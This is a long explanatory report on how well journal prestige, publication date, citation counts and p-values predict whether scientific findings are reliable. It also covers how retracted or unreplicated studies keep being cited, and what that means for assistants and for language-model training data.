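Citation counts are still useful for deciding what to check. An error in a paper with 8,000 citations has probably spread further than an error in one with 80, and a highly cited claim is more likely to have been tested in a replication or a large trial that an assistant can find. In the university's press release, Serra-Garcia similarly advises researchers to look for replication data whenever they cite work that is interesting or highly cited. Labeled citations would make this search easier. Brembs recommends CiTO, a scheme that lets authors mark whether they are citing a paper to support it, dispute it or use its methods, but he says that nearly every journal ignores it. Until journals adopt such a scheme, an assistant has to read the citing papers to learn whether any of them tested the claim.

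## Does a prestigious journal or a recent date make a finding safer?

Among established journals, prestige is a very poor guide to whether a claim will hold up, and a recent date is a mixed signal, even though there are decent reasons to trust both more than a citation count. Experts read a paper before a journal publishes it, and the most selective journals have many submissions to choose from. A recent paper can avoid an older one's mistakes and, in some fields, use better methods, but new claims have had little testing.

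### What selective journals select for

The most prestigious journals accept fewer than 10% of submissions, according to *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* (Brembs, 2018), as amended by a *Corrigendum* later that year. Reviewers work mainly from the manuscript. If they received the invented walking study, they could object that 40 students per group is too few, or that the conclusion goes beyond the data. They couldn't see two earlier experiments that the psychologist had run and left unpublished, and they could rarely tell whether chance had put the better memorisers in the walking group.

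Reviewers are also inconsistent. Peters and Ceci changed the authors' names on 12 articles that psychology journals had already accepted, then resubmitted them. Reviewers rejected most of them, citing serious methodological errors. Either the original reviewers missed real errors or the new reviewers reported errors that weren't there.

Selective journals want new and important results as well as sound ones. Brembs, Button and Munafò (2013), in *Deep impact*, cite a study of clinical trials in which more novel outcomes tended to appear in higher-ranked journals, although the link was weak. Novelty has a price, which a short calculation can show. Suppose researchers test O false hypotheses for every true one, use the usual 0.05 threshold, and publish only significant results. Then:

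Share of published findings that are false = O × 0.05 ÷ (O × 0.05 + power)

With 80% power and one false hypothesis for each true one, about 6% of published findings are false. If the hypotheses are more daring, with four false ones for each true one, the share rises to 20%. Stricter standards of evidence for daring claims could offset this.

### Statistical power in higher-ranked journals

*The N-Pact Factor* (Fraley and Vazire, 2014) compared six leading journals in social and personality psychology to see whether prestigious journals demand stronger evidence. It recorded the sample sizes of 1,934 studies from a random fifth of the empirical articles published from 2006 to 2010. The typical study had about 104 participants. The journals' median sample sizes, averaged over the five years, ranged from 73 in *Psychological Science* to 178 in the *Journal of Personality*. Studies of those sizes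 would have 40% and 77% power, respectively, to detect a typical effect in the field (an r of 0.20).

Journals with higher impact factors tended to publish smaller studies (r = −0.48), but with only six journals, a correlation that strong would turn up by chance about a third of the time. Subject matter explains part of the pattern, because personality researchers use larger samples than social psychologists. Within the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, the median sample size was 122 in the personality section and 79 in the section on attitudes.

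According to the formula above, if half of the tested hypotheses are true, 6% of significant findings would be false in the *Journal of Personality* and 11% in *Psychological Science*, the two journals at the extremes. If only a fifth are true, the figures are 21% and 33%. The plausibility of the hypothesis therefore affects the risk of a false finding more than the choice of journal does.

Szucs and Ioannidis (2017), in *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power*, used software to extract 26,841 statistical tests from 3,801 papers published between January 2011 and August 2014. The papers came from 18 journals with impact factors from about 2 to 17. Journals with higher impact factors tended to publish studies with lower statistical power, with correlations of −0.42 to −0.46 depending on the size of the effect. Szucs and Ioannidis attribute this to cognitive neuroscience,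 which had the highest-ranked journals in the sample and the smallest studies, because scanning brains is expensive. Median power to detect a medium-sized effect was 40% in cognitive neuroscience and 60% in psychology.

An assistant would therefore be misusing the result if it trusted a psychology paper less because it appeared in a high-impact journal. When Brembs and colleagues plotted statistical power against impact factor for 650 neuroscience studies, they found no correlation (−0.01). Power depends on the sample size, which an assistant can usually find in the paper, so it has little reason to guess power from the journal's name.

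### Other checks on published papers

Brembs collected comparisons from several other fields, all of which checked the published papers directly.

| What researchers checked | Result in higher-ranked journals |
|---|---|
| Fit of molecular models with known atomic distances and angles | Worse than average in five top journals |
| Size of reported links between genes and psychiatric traits | Larger overestimates, from smaller samples |
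| Animal experiments that report random assignment | Fewer |
| Animal experiments that report blind assessment of outcomes | No clear difference |
| Gene names that spreadsheet software had turned into dates or numbers | More errors |
| Duplicated images in biomedical papers | Fewer |
| Criteria for strong evidence in medicine | More met in two studies, no link in two others |

The molecular models are the most persuasive evidence against prestigious journals, because the quality score adjusts for how difficult each molecule is to model. The gene-name result is weaker evidence, since top journals may publish longer lists of genes. The evidence on misreported p-values conflicts. Brembs cites an analysis of 18 journals that found more of these errors in journals with higher impact factors, but Dougherty and Horne found fewer in such journals, using a much larger collection.

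Brembs also campaigns on this subject and, with Button and Munafò, has proposed abandoning journals. Still, none of these checks showed a large advantage for top journals, as some should have if prestige were a strong sign of reliability.

### Why top journals retract more papers

Top journals retract a larger share of their papers. Fang and Casadevall compared the impact factors of 17 journals with their retraction rates from 2001 to 2010. Journals with higher impact factors tended to have higher retraction rates, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* had the highest, according to the Brazilian science magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*. Impact factor accounted for 77% of the variation between the journals. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) also reports the highest retraction rates among top journals.

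The usual explanation for the higher retraction rate in prestigious journals is that prominent papers have more readers, some of whom have strong reasons to look for mistakes. Brembs called this explanation "very reasonable" in a 2015 blog post, but Brembs and colleagues had already argued that it could account for only some of the extra retractions. They reasoned that extra readers should also produce extra citations, yet journal rank explains only about 10% to 30% of the variation in citations.

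That argument fails because the 77% describes averages for whole journals, while the 10% to 30% describes individual papers, which vary far more. Average citations per journal would track impact factor almost perfectly, because the impact factor is itself an average of citations. Extra scrutiny could therefore explain much more of the pattern than Brembs and colleagues allow. By 2018 Brembs considered retractions "rather useless" for judging journals, partly because nobody can measure how hard readers look for errors.

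Raw counts of retractions can mislead in the other direction. *Comprehensive Analysis of Retracted Publications in Dentistry* found that journals with impact factors below four issued 89% of retractions, but that percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many papers those journals published. Rates can mislead too. *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature*, which covered 1,796 journals, found that one prolific fraudster or one editorial blunder can greatly change a journal's figures.

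The dispute hardly matters to a reader deciding whether to believe a claim, because retractions are rare. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) reports estimates of 0.2 to 0.8 retractions per 1,000 papers. *Retracted publications in medical journals* reports 2.1 per 1,000 for 131 top-ranked medical journals. Even if low-ranked medical journals retracted nothing, the difference would be about 2 papers per 1,000. In the social sciences, roughly 500 per 1,000 fail to replicate.

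### Four hundred papers on fruit fly immunity

A better test is to check individual claims against other publications. *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability* did this for papers on fruit fly immunity published between 1959 and 2011. Specialists identified more than a thousand claims and searched for evidence on each. They judged 61% verified, 7.5% partly verified and 6.8% challenged. They found no tests of another 23.8%.

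The team also ran experiments on some of the untested claims, and only 16% held up. That figure is too low for untested claims in general, because the team picked ones that looked suspicious or were easy to test. The 61% may be too high, since results that agree with earlier work may be easier to publish. The team added this possibility to its discussion after a reviewer raised it.

Claims from the most prestigious journals did worse in the raw comparison. The link was no longer statistically significant once the model accounted for other factors, including the rank of the authors' university, but it became significant again when impact factor replaced the broad journal categories. Because the result depends on these choices, it is only weak evidence of a link.

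The same reviewer found a more serious problem. The model grouped untested claims with verified ones. If other laboratories seldom bother to test claims from minor journals, those claims remain untested and count in the journals' favour. Leaving them out made the link with journal rank much weaker. (The link with university rank survived nearly every version of the analysis, with claims from highly ranked universities more likely to be challenged.)

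Among established journals, an assistant should keep its estimate of a finding's reliability close to the base rate. Dougherty and Horne's replication data give no clear reason to adjust it for a journal's prestige.

### Journals with little review, and preprints

The evidence so far compares respectable journals with one another, not with outlets that barely check their papers. According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account, the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023, and a single Sage journal retracted nearly 700 in April 2025. The number of journals with more than 20 retractions in a year rose from two in 2014 to 34 in 2022, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Making Sense of Retractions and Tackling Research Misconduct* (2024).

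When a journal withdraws hundreds of papers at once, its review process has failed, and its remaining papers deserve suspicion too. Journals are slow to clear up such problems. The same editor cites an analysis of more than 17,000 papers that readers had criticised on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Only 21.5% received a correction. An assistant should therefore check whether a journal has had mass retractions, which is more useful than checking its impact factor.

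A preprint is a manuscript that researchers post publicly before a journal has accepted it. The replication projects described earlier tested claims from journals, so their replication rates of roughly 50% don't apply to preprints. A preprint could be a careless draft or a paper that a good journal will print almost unchanged six months later. Without a measured base rate, the preprint label justifies more uncertainty but doesn't prove poor quality.

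Some preprints, such as the fruit fly study, have had more visible review than most journal articles. The journal eLife published the study as a "reviewed preprint", alongside the reviewers' criticisms and the authors' replies. The editors called the evidence "solid" but asked for more analysis. Readers can see where the reviewers thought the journal-rank result was weak, which they couldn't do if the journal kept its reviews secret. The authors also report that in the more than six months after they made the papers public, readers' comments led them to change the status of only three claims. That is reassuring if, as they believe, many specialists checked the list.

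For a preprint, an assistant should look for a later journal version, read any public reviews and use the latest numbers, because authors often revise their analyses. A preprint's sample size and design matter as much as a journal article's.

### Stronger results in recent psychology

The best evidence that newer papers are more reliable comes from *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (Bogdan, 2025), which covers 240,355 empirical psychology articles from 2004 to 2024. Bogdan started with 643,571 records from five large publishers, used software to extract the p-values from the results section of each article that had one, and kept the articles with at least two significant results.

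Bogdan called a p-value below 0.01 strong and one from 0.01 up to 0.05 weak, and calculated what share of each article's significant p-values were weak. If an effect doesn't exist, about 80% of significant p-values will be weak, because the range from 0.01 to 0.05 covers four fifths of the range below 0.05. If the effect is real and the study has 80% power, only about 26% will be weak. A paper full of values like 0.03 and 0.04 therefore suggests low power, selective reporting or both. Bogdan tested the measure on 113 replication attempts, and it correctly predicted 63.7% of the outcomes.

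The average share of weak p-values fell from 32% in 2004–2011 to nearly 26% in 2024, with declines in every branch of psychology. Larger samples are a likely reason. Bogdan writes in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began* that the median sample in social psychology rose from between 80 and 100 participants to about 250. Reported effect sizes fell over the same period, as expected if larger studies produce less inflated estimates.

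Leading psychology journals used to publish weaker results than other journals, but they now publish slightly stronger ones. A journal near the top of the ranking has about 2% fewer weak p-values than one near the bottom. Lower-ranked journals vary more, and some publish results as strong as those in the leading journals.

Papers with stronger results also attract more citations, and this link has grown. Among articles from 2020 to 2024, those in which less than 10% of p-values were weak received 22% more citations than those in which more than 60% were. Bogdan notes that the studies which found that replicable work was not cited more, including the two main ones in the previous section, relied mostly on papers from before 2017, so their findings and Bogdan's may each be right for their own period. But the link is still tiny for individual papers. The standardised coefficient was −0.036,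 so citations and weak p-values share roughly a thousandth of their variation. Bogdan's data are therefore no reason for an assistant to start trusting citation counts.

A p-value is also only an indirect measure of replicability. A large online survey can produce very strong p-values for an association with a mundane explanation, while a careful experiment on infants may produce weak ones because infants are hard to recruit. Bogdan found that survey and correlational research tended to have stronger p-values, and that research from top universities had weaker ones, largely because those universities favoured expensive topics such as clinical and biological psychology. The sample also excluded general journals like *Science*, so it can't show whether the improvement extended to the journals where the citation gap was widest.

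### No clear trend in actual replications

SCORE tests this more directly because its teams replicated papers from different years. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports no significant effect of publication year for papers from 2009 to 2018 (P = 0.14).

This doesn't contradict Bogdan. SCORE's papers stop in 2018, only a few years after sample sizes in psychology began to climb quickly, and most come from other disciplines. The test also had little power. If its 164 papers were split into an older and a newer half, the replication rates of the two halves would have to differ by about 22 percentage points for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

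The improvement that Bogdan measured probably corresponds to a much smaller rise in the replication rate. If, for illustration, 70% of results with strong p-values replicate and 30% of those with weak ones do, cutting the share of weak results from 32% to 26% would raise the overall replication rate from 57% to about 60%. The true gain could be larger if reforms such as registering study plans in advance have also made strong p-values more trustworthy, but SCORE could easily have missed a gain several times as large as the one in this example.

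Fruit fly research seems to have gone in the opposite direction from psychology. *Scientists investigate 400 biological cold cases*, a summary from EPFL, the Swiss university behind the project, reports that the share of claims that failed to reproduce tended to grow over time, as the field became more popular. An assistant could reasonably start with a few points more confidence in a psychology paper from 2024 than in one from 2008, but it shouldn't favor newer papers in other fields without evidence.

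### Why first estimates are often too high

Even where methods have improved, the first paper on a question is likely to overstate the effect. Suppose ten laboratories independently run the walking study with 80 students each, and a walk really adds 0.6 words. Each laboratory has about a 14% chance of a significant result, so the chance that at least one gets one is about 78%. That laboratory writes a paper first, while the others assume they did something wrong. Any significant result from a study this small will be at least twice the true effect, so the first published estimate will be too. Later estimates will come down as larger studies appear and journals become willing to publish smaller effects.

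Researchers use the term "decline effect" for reported effects that shrink in later studies. Brembs and colleagues illustrate it with studies of whether a variant of the gene DRD2 raises the risk of alcoholism. The early papers reported larger effects than the later ones and appeared in journals with higher impact factors. In a broader set of 81 studies linking genes to psychiatric traits, papers in higher-ranked journals overestimated the effect more. So a brand-new result in a famous journal may well have the most inflated effect size, even though it looks like the safest kind of source.

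New papers have also had less time for anyone to find their faults. The FORRT Replication Atlas page *Studies published in the 2020s*, part of a public catalogue of replications, lists several findings from 2025 with the note "no replication on record". Retractions are slow as well. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013) found an average of 33 months between publication and retraction for 2,047 papers. The average was about 24 months for papers published after 2002, but partly because slower retractions of recent papers had not happened yet. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that retraction took more than 39 months for a quarter of the retracted papers on microRNAs, small molecules that researchers study as possible signs of disease. The lack of a retraction or failed replication is therefore almost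 no reassurance about a paper that is six months old.

### The date of the paper and the date of the evidence

An older claim is safer only if someone has tested it since it was published. The newest papers in the fruit fly project were from 2011, yet nearly a quarter of the claims had no published test when the team searched for one. An old claim that nobody has checked may be no safer than a new one, and it probably rests on older methods.

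Sorting papers by date doesn't solve this. Suppose the walking study appeared in 2008 and found an advantage of 1.5 words. In 2022, a laboratory repeated it with 1,000 students and found an advantage of 0.6 words, but a review published in 2025 mentions only the original result. An assistant that prefers recent papers will choose the review and give the user the 2008 figure. One that avoids old papers may skip the 2008 claim entirely, although it now has better evidence than most claims published this year.

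For each claim, an assistant should find out when someone last collected new data on the question, and how large and well designed that study was. It should trace a figure in a review back to the study that produced it. If it finds no replication, it should tell the user so and say how old the original data are, especially if the only estimate comes from the first paper on the subject.

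## Do citations stop when a finding fails or is retracted?

Citations rarely stop in either case. Psychologists cite a finding almost as often after a failed replication as before it. Citations to a biomedical paper fall by more than half within two years of a retraction, but researchers who still cite it seldom mention the retraction.

### Citations after a failed replication

The 2015 psychology project offers a convenient test because it reported results for about a hundred articles of the same age at the same time. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, traced citations to 98 of these articles, all from 2008, before and after the project's report. Most papers lose citations as they age, so a drop after 2015 would prove little by itself. Von Hippel compared the articles that had failed to replicate with the ones that had succeeded. For illustration, if both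 groups started at 10 citations a year, and the failures fell to 8 and the successes to 8.6, the failures would have lost about 7% relative to the successes.

After a failed replication, the estimated relative loss in citations to the original studies was 5% to 9%, which was not significantly different from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited one of the original studies also cited the replication.

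Clark and colleagues, who estimated the 14% decline mentioned earlier, studied a larger sample, 228 papers that had all failed to replicate. They also found that the decline grew over time. In Times Higher Education's *Papers that fail to replicate ‘less likely to be cited’*, Paul Connor, one of the researchers, likewise describes a gradual fall in yearly citations. Von Hippel's article appeared only seven years after the replications, so it could have missed part of a slow decline. It may also matter that the project published 100 replications in a single article whose title names none of the findings, so anyone looking up one of the original papers could easily overlook the replication.

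The two estimates are closer than they look, since a nonsignificant 5% to 9% doesn't rule out 14%. Either figure is small in practice. A paper that would otherwise have gained 200 citations over the next ten years would still gain 172 after a 14% decline. If 3% of the citing articles also cited the replication, only about five of the 172 would point the reader to it. (The 12% acknowledgement rate reported earlier is higher, probably because it counts any mention of the failure or of mixed evidence.)

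Researchers can have good reasons to cite a finding that failed once. The replication may have missed a small effect, or the researchers may need the paper for its method. But they would be expected to mention the failure and explain why they still rely on the finding, and few do. Pesquisa FAPESP describes an analysis of influential psychology papers whose conclusions new experiments had contradicted. Positive citations fell slightly and negative ones rose slightly, but most citing papers ignored the contradiction. Only half of those that acknowledged it defended the original with arguments or evidence.

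### A larger analysis from the FORRT library

FORRT, the group behind the Replication Atlas, is studying the same question with far more replications. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Did you know this study was replicated?*, FORRT's library, FLoRA, contained more than 2,100 pairs of original studies and replications. One of the lists used to build it focused on seminal findings, so it may not represent ordinary papers well. The citation study is part of FORRT's *Making Replications Count*, a publicly funded British project that also builds tools to show readers whether anyone has tried to replicate a study.

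A postdoctoral researcher at Birkbeck, University of London, presented the study in a 2026 conference talk, *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?*, with Lukas Wallrich and Lukas Röseler as co-authors. The researchers drew on more than 1,000 replications from different fields. Their method estimates how many citations a paper would have received if its replication had not failed:

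1. They match papers that failed a replication with similar control papers.
2. They fit a model to yearly citations in the absence of a failure, which means the control papers in all years and the failed papers in the years before their failure. The model gives each paper its own usual level and each calendar year its own adjustment.
3. They use the model to predict the failed papers' citations in later years.
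4. They subtract the prediction from the actual count. If the model predicts 12 citations in a year and the paper gets 10, the failure cost it about 17%.

They then test whether the loss depends on factors such as the journal's rank or whether the original is free to read. They described the results as preliminary when they presented the work in May 2026, and the public summary includes no estimate of the loss.

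FORRT's *FLoRA Citation Impact Explorer* offers a simpler version that anyone can use. It aligns original studies by the year of their first published replication, then plots how their citations change around that year and how often later papers cite the original and the replication together. This simpler model can mislead if the effect of a replication grows over time, as Clark and colleagues found, because it compares papers with later replications partly against papers replicated earlier, whose own citations are still falling. Until the full estimates appear, the best guess for psychology is a citation loss of roughly 5% to 14%, which may not apply to other fields.

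### How far retraction reduces citations

Retraction has a much larger effect. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) compared 11,788 papers that journals retracted between 2000 and 2021 with other papers from the same journals and years. In each of the five years before the retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after the retraction and 0.47 a year later.

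In the second year, the retracted papers received 53% fewer citations than the controls. But they had previously received 1.3 times as many as the controls, so the fall to 0.47 times as many is a loss of about 64%. The 64% figure is the better estimate of the retraction's effect, because the ratio had been steady for five years and there was no other obvious reason for it to collapse just then. The papers still received about two citations each in the second year.

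Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* describes a 2012 study in which Furman, Jensen and Murray also found that citations fell quickly after retraction. They compared retracted biomedical papers with the articles printed immediately before and after them in the same journal, and the retracted papers ended up with about 65% fewer citations.

The penalty also depends on how well known the paper is. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, matched 5,256 retracted papers with papers of the same year, journal, discipline and citation count up to the retraction. Highly cited papers lost more citations, as expected, since they had more to lose. They also tended to lose a larger share, although the evidence for this is weaker. Papers with more than 30 citations lost a significantly larger share than papers with 1 to 8 (p = 0.03), but neither group differed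 clearly from the papers in between.

Memon and colleagues had expected this from a simple model of gossip, in which each person has never heard of a false finding, believes it, or has learned of its retraction. People pass on only news that is relevant to the listener, and a retraction is relevant only to someone who has heard of the finding. News of a retraction therefore spreads when many people know the original and dies out when few do. In keeping with the model, highly cited papers also got more attention online around the time of their retraction.

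One study found that retractions and other notices had almost no effect on citations. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes the study, a 2026 preprint by Studd, Avenell, Grey and Bolland on 172 papers about clinical trials, all from one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, attached expressions of concern to 38 and other notices to 41, and left 70 unmarked. Citations to both marked and unmarked papers rose until roughly four to five years after publication, then declined at a similar rate.

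This result probably doesn't generalise. Only 23 of the papers had been retracted, and the notices came an average of five years after publication, when citations were about to fall anyway. Readers who heard of the concerns may also have avoided the author's unmarked papers, which would hide the effect of a notice. The four researchers think their result applies more widely because the trials appeared in 65 journals, but Jodi Schneider, who studies retractions at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Retraction Watch that she was less convinced. The larger matched comparisons deserve more weight, though this case does show that a late and obscure notice may have very little effect on citations.

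### How few citations mention the retraction

The citations that remain after a 64% fall would be less worrying if they warned readers about the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, checked whether citations in biomedicine do this. They searched more than two million open-access articles for sentences citing the 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They counted a citation as post-retraction only if it appeared in a later calendar year, so that authors had time to learn of the retraction. This left 13,252 mentions in 9,122 papers.

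Only 722 of these mentions (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction, even though Hsiao and Schneider used fairly generous criteria. They looked for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn" in the citing sentence and the five sentences on either side, and they accepted a reference to the retraction notice anywhere in the paper. If one mention in a paper acknowledged the retraction, they counted the paper's other mentions of the same work as acknowledging it too. A search for particular words will miss some warnings, such as a remark that a finding is "discredited", but probably too few to change the overall result.

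Some authors had also submitted their papers before the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider cite a median of 224 days between submission and publication in medical journals and a maximum of almost three years. This delay can't explain later citations, and how authors used the retracted papers did not clearly change as more time passed after the retraction.

The rate of acknowledgement varies enormously between cases. These figures come from earlier studies that Hsiao and Schneider collected:

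| Retracted work | Citations checked | Share that acknowledged the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, 2011–2018 | 502 | 72% |
| Two Covid-19 papers | 200 | 48% |
| 20 papers by the anaesthetist Scott Reuben | 267 | 26% |
| 46 psychology papers | 131 | 16% |
| 47 radiation oncology papers | 407 | 7% |
| 81 dentistry papers | 685 | 5% |
| 265 papers in the medical database MEDLINE | 4,917 | 4% |
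| 54 papers on a diagnostic imaging method | 559 | 1% |

Newspapers covered the cases near the top. For an ordinary retracted paper, the rate is usually below 7%.

### Retracted trials in medical reviews and guidelines

In medicine, systematic reviews should catch bad trials. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, and a meta-analysis combines their results into one estimate, which committees use to write treatment guidelines. An assistant would normally trust such a review over a single trial, with good reason.

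Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, tested this safeguard in a project called VITALITY. They identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials and looked for reviews that had included their data. About a quarter of the trials (312) had entered at least one meta-analysis, and they turned up in 847 reviews. The team first recalculated the meta-analyses as published and kept the 3,902 that it could match almost exactly. It then removed the retracted trials and calculated each one again, with these results:

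- The direction of the effect reversed in 8.4%.
- The result gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%.
- At least one of these two changes occurred in 20.6%, and both occurred in 3.9%.
- The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%.

Xu and colleagues considered a meta-analysis substantially affected if its result changed direction and either changed significance or stayed significant. They found 218 such meta-analyses in 68 reviews.

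These percentages apply only to meta-analyses that contained a retracted trial. A changed result also doesn't always mean that false data had misled the reviewers, because removing any trial from a small meta-analysis reduces the amount of data and can push a p-value over 0.05. The effect reversed direction about as often when the trials had been retracted for reasons other than their data (8.0%) as when the data were the problem (8.5%), so some of the changes probably came from losing a trial of any kind. The odds of a reversal were 2.6 times as high in meta-analyses with 10 studies as in those with 20 or more.

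Removing retracted trials sometimes left little or no evidence. A 2006 review of drugs against nausea after surgery pooled 19 trials that compared droperidol with granisetron. Patients who took droperidol appeared to have a 36% higher risk of nausea, but journals have since retracted 16 of the trials, and the other three show no clear difference. The review also used eight trials to compare dizziness in patients who took droperidol or a placebo, and journals have retracted all eight. A 2014 guideline that relied on the review described the safety of antiemetic drugs as "well established".

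Xu and colleagues found 157 guidelines and similar documents that cited the 68 affected reviews. That is an upper limit on the number of guidelines affected, because a guideline can cite a review without using the result that changed. The nausea guideline, for example, did not use the comparison between droperidol and granisetron.

Of the 847 contaminated reviews, 523 came out before any of their trials had been retracted, so the reviewers could not have known. Most of those reviews have never been corrected. The other 324 (38%) appeared after at least one of the retractions, when checking the reference list would have revealed the problem. An assistant therefore needs to check whether any of a review's trials have been retracted before relying on it.

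### How withdrawn claims keep circulating

Careless copying is probably the most common reason retracted papers continue to be cited. For example, a doctoral student reads a review that mentions a 2005 trial, repeats the sentence in her introduction and copies the reference. She never opens the trial's web page, where the retraction notice appears. Hsiao and Schneider's figures fit this account, though they can't prove it. After a retraction, 61% of mentions were in introductions or discussions and only 5% were in methods sections, where researchers describe what they used. In 79% of cases, the citing paper mentioned the retracted work only once, compared with 70% before the retraction.

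Careful readers can miss a retraction too. If a researcher downloaded the trial in 2007, her saved copy didn't change when the journal retracted the paper a year later. She may read it closely and cite it accurately ten years on without knowing about the retraction. Reference managers can warn her, but only if the retraction is recorded where the software looks. One reader of Retraction Watch downloaded the records of 47 retracted papers in bulk and found that the retraction appeared only in the field for article type, so the reader's reference manager gave no alert.

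Even someone who looks for a retraction notice may not find it, depending on where they search. Hsiao and Schneider cite a check of 150 retracted papers on publishers' websites and in six databases. PubMed labelled all 150, but CINAHL, a database for nursing and allied health, labelled none. On the publishers' sites, 12% of the PDFs had no label and about a quarter of the papers had no link to the notice.

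Failed replications are even harder to notice, because journals don't mark the original paper. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Little Help to “Self-Correction”*, von Hippel partly blames search engines such as Google Scholar, which favour papers with many past citations. The original has had years longer to collect citations, so the replication appears further down the page. Von Hippel would like search engines to prioritise replications and journals to require authors to cite them alongside the original.

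In the last route, a review describes the withdrawn trial and a later paper cites the review for the same claim, so the trial does not appear in the later paper's reference list.

### One falsified trial, eleven years later

In December 2005 the journal *Chest* published a randomised trial which reported that a diet rich in omega-3 fatty acids reduced inflammation in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and helped them exercise. The journal retracted the trial in October 2008 because the university had determined that one of the authors falsified data. No other randomised trial had the same aims, so researchers who wanted to make the claim had no sound trial to cite instead.

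Researchers then traced the paper's citations to the end of 2019, in a case study that Hsiao and Schneider summarise. Only 5 of the 112 later citations they could examine mentioned the retraction, and members of the team tracing the citations wrote three of those. In the Web of Science database, citations of the trial rose from 7 in the two years before the retraction to 14 in the two years after. Of the 107 citing works that did not mention the retraction, 44 described the trial's methods or results in some detail, including teaching material for doctors on clinical nutrition.

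The team also took 35 recent papers that described the trial without a warning and read 152 of the works that cited them. In 23 of the 152, a statement seemed to rest at least partly on the falsified data, although the work did not cite the trial. The statements in all 23 works came from four reviews, and 18 of them came from one 2012 review.

For example, a 2018 laboratory study of lung damage from dust cited the 2012 review to support the rationale for its experiment, that omega-3 fatty acids may help in inflammatory lung conditions, including COPD. A paragraph of that review describes the falsified trial's results. Software that compares the 2018 study's references with a list of retracted papers would find nothing wrong, because the review itself was never retracted. A reader would have to find the review's passage on COPD and check the references there to discover the problem.

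The retraction was also unusually hard to see. The team searched for the trial on 12 digital platforms and found no retraction mark on any full-text PDF or web page. On ScienceDirect, the publisher's platform, a search for the trial's title listed the retraction notice 82nd of 194 results.

This is a single, atypical case, since most retracted papers lose citations. The 23 second-hand uses are possible but unproven, because some authors may have had other grounds for what they wrote. Still, the case shows why a claim may depend on retracted work even when the reference list contains none.

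Discarding every paper that cites a retracted one would be an overreaction. Mohasel Arjomandi followed 10.5 million biomedical papers from 2015 to 2023, of which 2.1% cited a paper that journals had retracted by January 2024. Over the next 33 months, journals retracted 0.27% of the papers with one such reference, compared with 0.035% of the papers with none. The risk was almost eight times as high, but more than 99% of the papers with a retracted reference were not retracted. The retracted reference matters if the claim in question depends on it.

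### What this means for text that models learn from

A language model learns partly from text like this, and a retraction does not change the older papers that cite the retracted work. A sentence from 2007 that praises the omega-3 trial reads the same after 2008, so a model may learn from it without any sign that the journal later withdrew the evidence.

Hsiao and Schneider's data give a rough idea of how rarely text that cites retracted papers acknowledges the retraction. Excluding the year of retraction, they found 28,439 mentions from before a retraction and 13,252 from after it. Only 722 of these 41,691 mentions acknowledged the retraction, or about one for every 57 that didn't. For the omega-3 trial, the team examined 144 citing works and found that 139 gave no warning, or about 28 for every one that did.

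Removing duplicate documents from the training data would not help much, because the finding is repeated in separate papers with different wording. Favouring recent papers would not help much either, since most authors who cite a retracted work after its retraction don't mention the retraction. When a finding fails to replicate, more papers probably repeat it than mention the failure, since few authors cite failed replications.

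The counts overstate the problem in one respect, because training data can also contain retraction notices, news reports and encyclopedia articles, and a model may learn more from a few clear corrections than from many passing mentions. But most of these corrections concern famous cases. Training data probably contains many warnings about Wakefield's vaccine paper and very few about an obscure trial in dentistry, where Memon and colleagues' results suggest that news of the retraction hardly spread. Testing a model on famous retractions will therefore tell a developer little about how it handles obscure ones.

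## Which signals predict whether a finding will replicate?

The strength of the statistical evidence in a paper predicts replication much better than its citation count or its journal's prestige does. Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled several replication projects and found that 74% of original findings with a p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of significant findings with a higher p-value. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, mention this split as a practical alternative to collecting expert forecasts.

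Still, about a quarter of the findings with strong p-values failed to replicate. Researchers have tried to improve on splitting findings by p-value with statistical models, expert forecasts and machine learning, but the gains so far are modest.

### The numbers in the paper

A study's p-value, sample size and effect size overlap as evidence, because any two of them roughly determine the third. The invented walking study found an advantage of 1.5 words among 80 students, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. With 2,000 students, an advantage of only about 0.3 words would give the same p-value. An assistant that credits a paper for its small p-value, and then again for its large sample and large effect, counts some of the evidence twice.

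Large effects are an ambiguous sign. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that SCORE claims with larger original effects tended to have larger replication effects, with a rank correlation of 0.43. But in a study as small as the walking one, a large effect may be mostly luck.

Statistical power can mislead in a similar way. When people calculate a study's power by assuming that the true effect equals the reported one, the result is only the p-value in another form, as Vu and Faridani point out. It is more useful to calculate the study's power to detect an effect of ordinary size. The walking study had about 14% power to detect an r of 0.10, the median effect in SCORE's replications.

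The type of claim matters as well. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained models on four replication projects. Sample size, effect size and whether the claim was about a simple effect or an interaction all helped to predict the outcomes. "Walking improves recall" is a simple effect, while "walking improves recall more in the morning than in the evening" is an interaction, which researchers need a much larger sample to estimate equally well.

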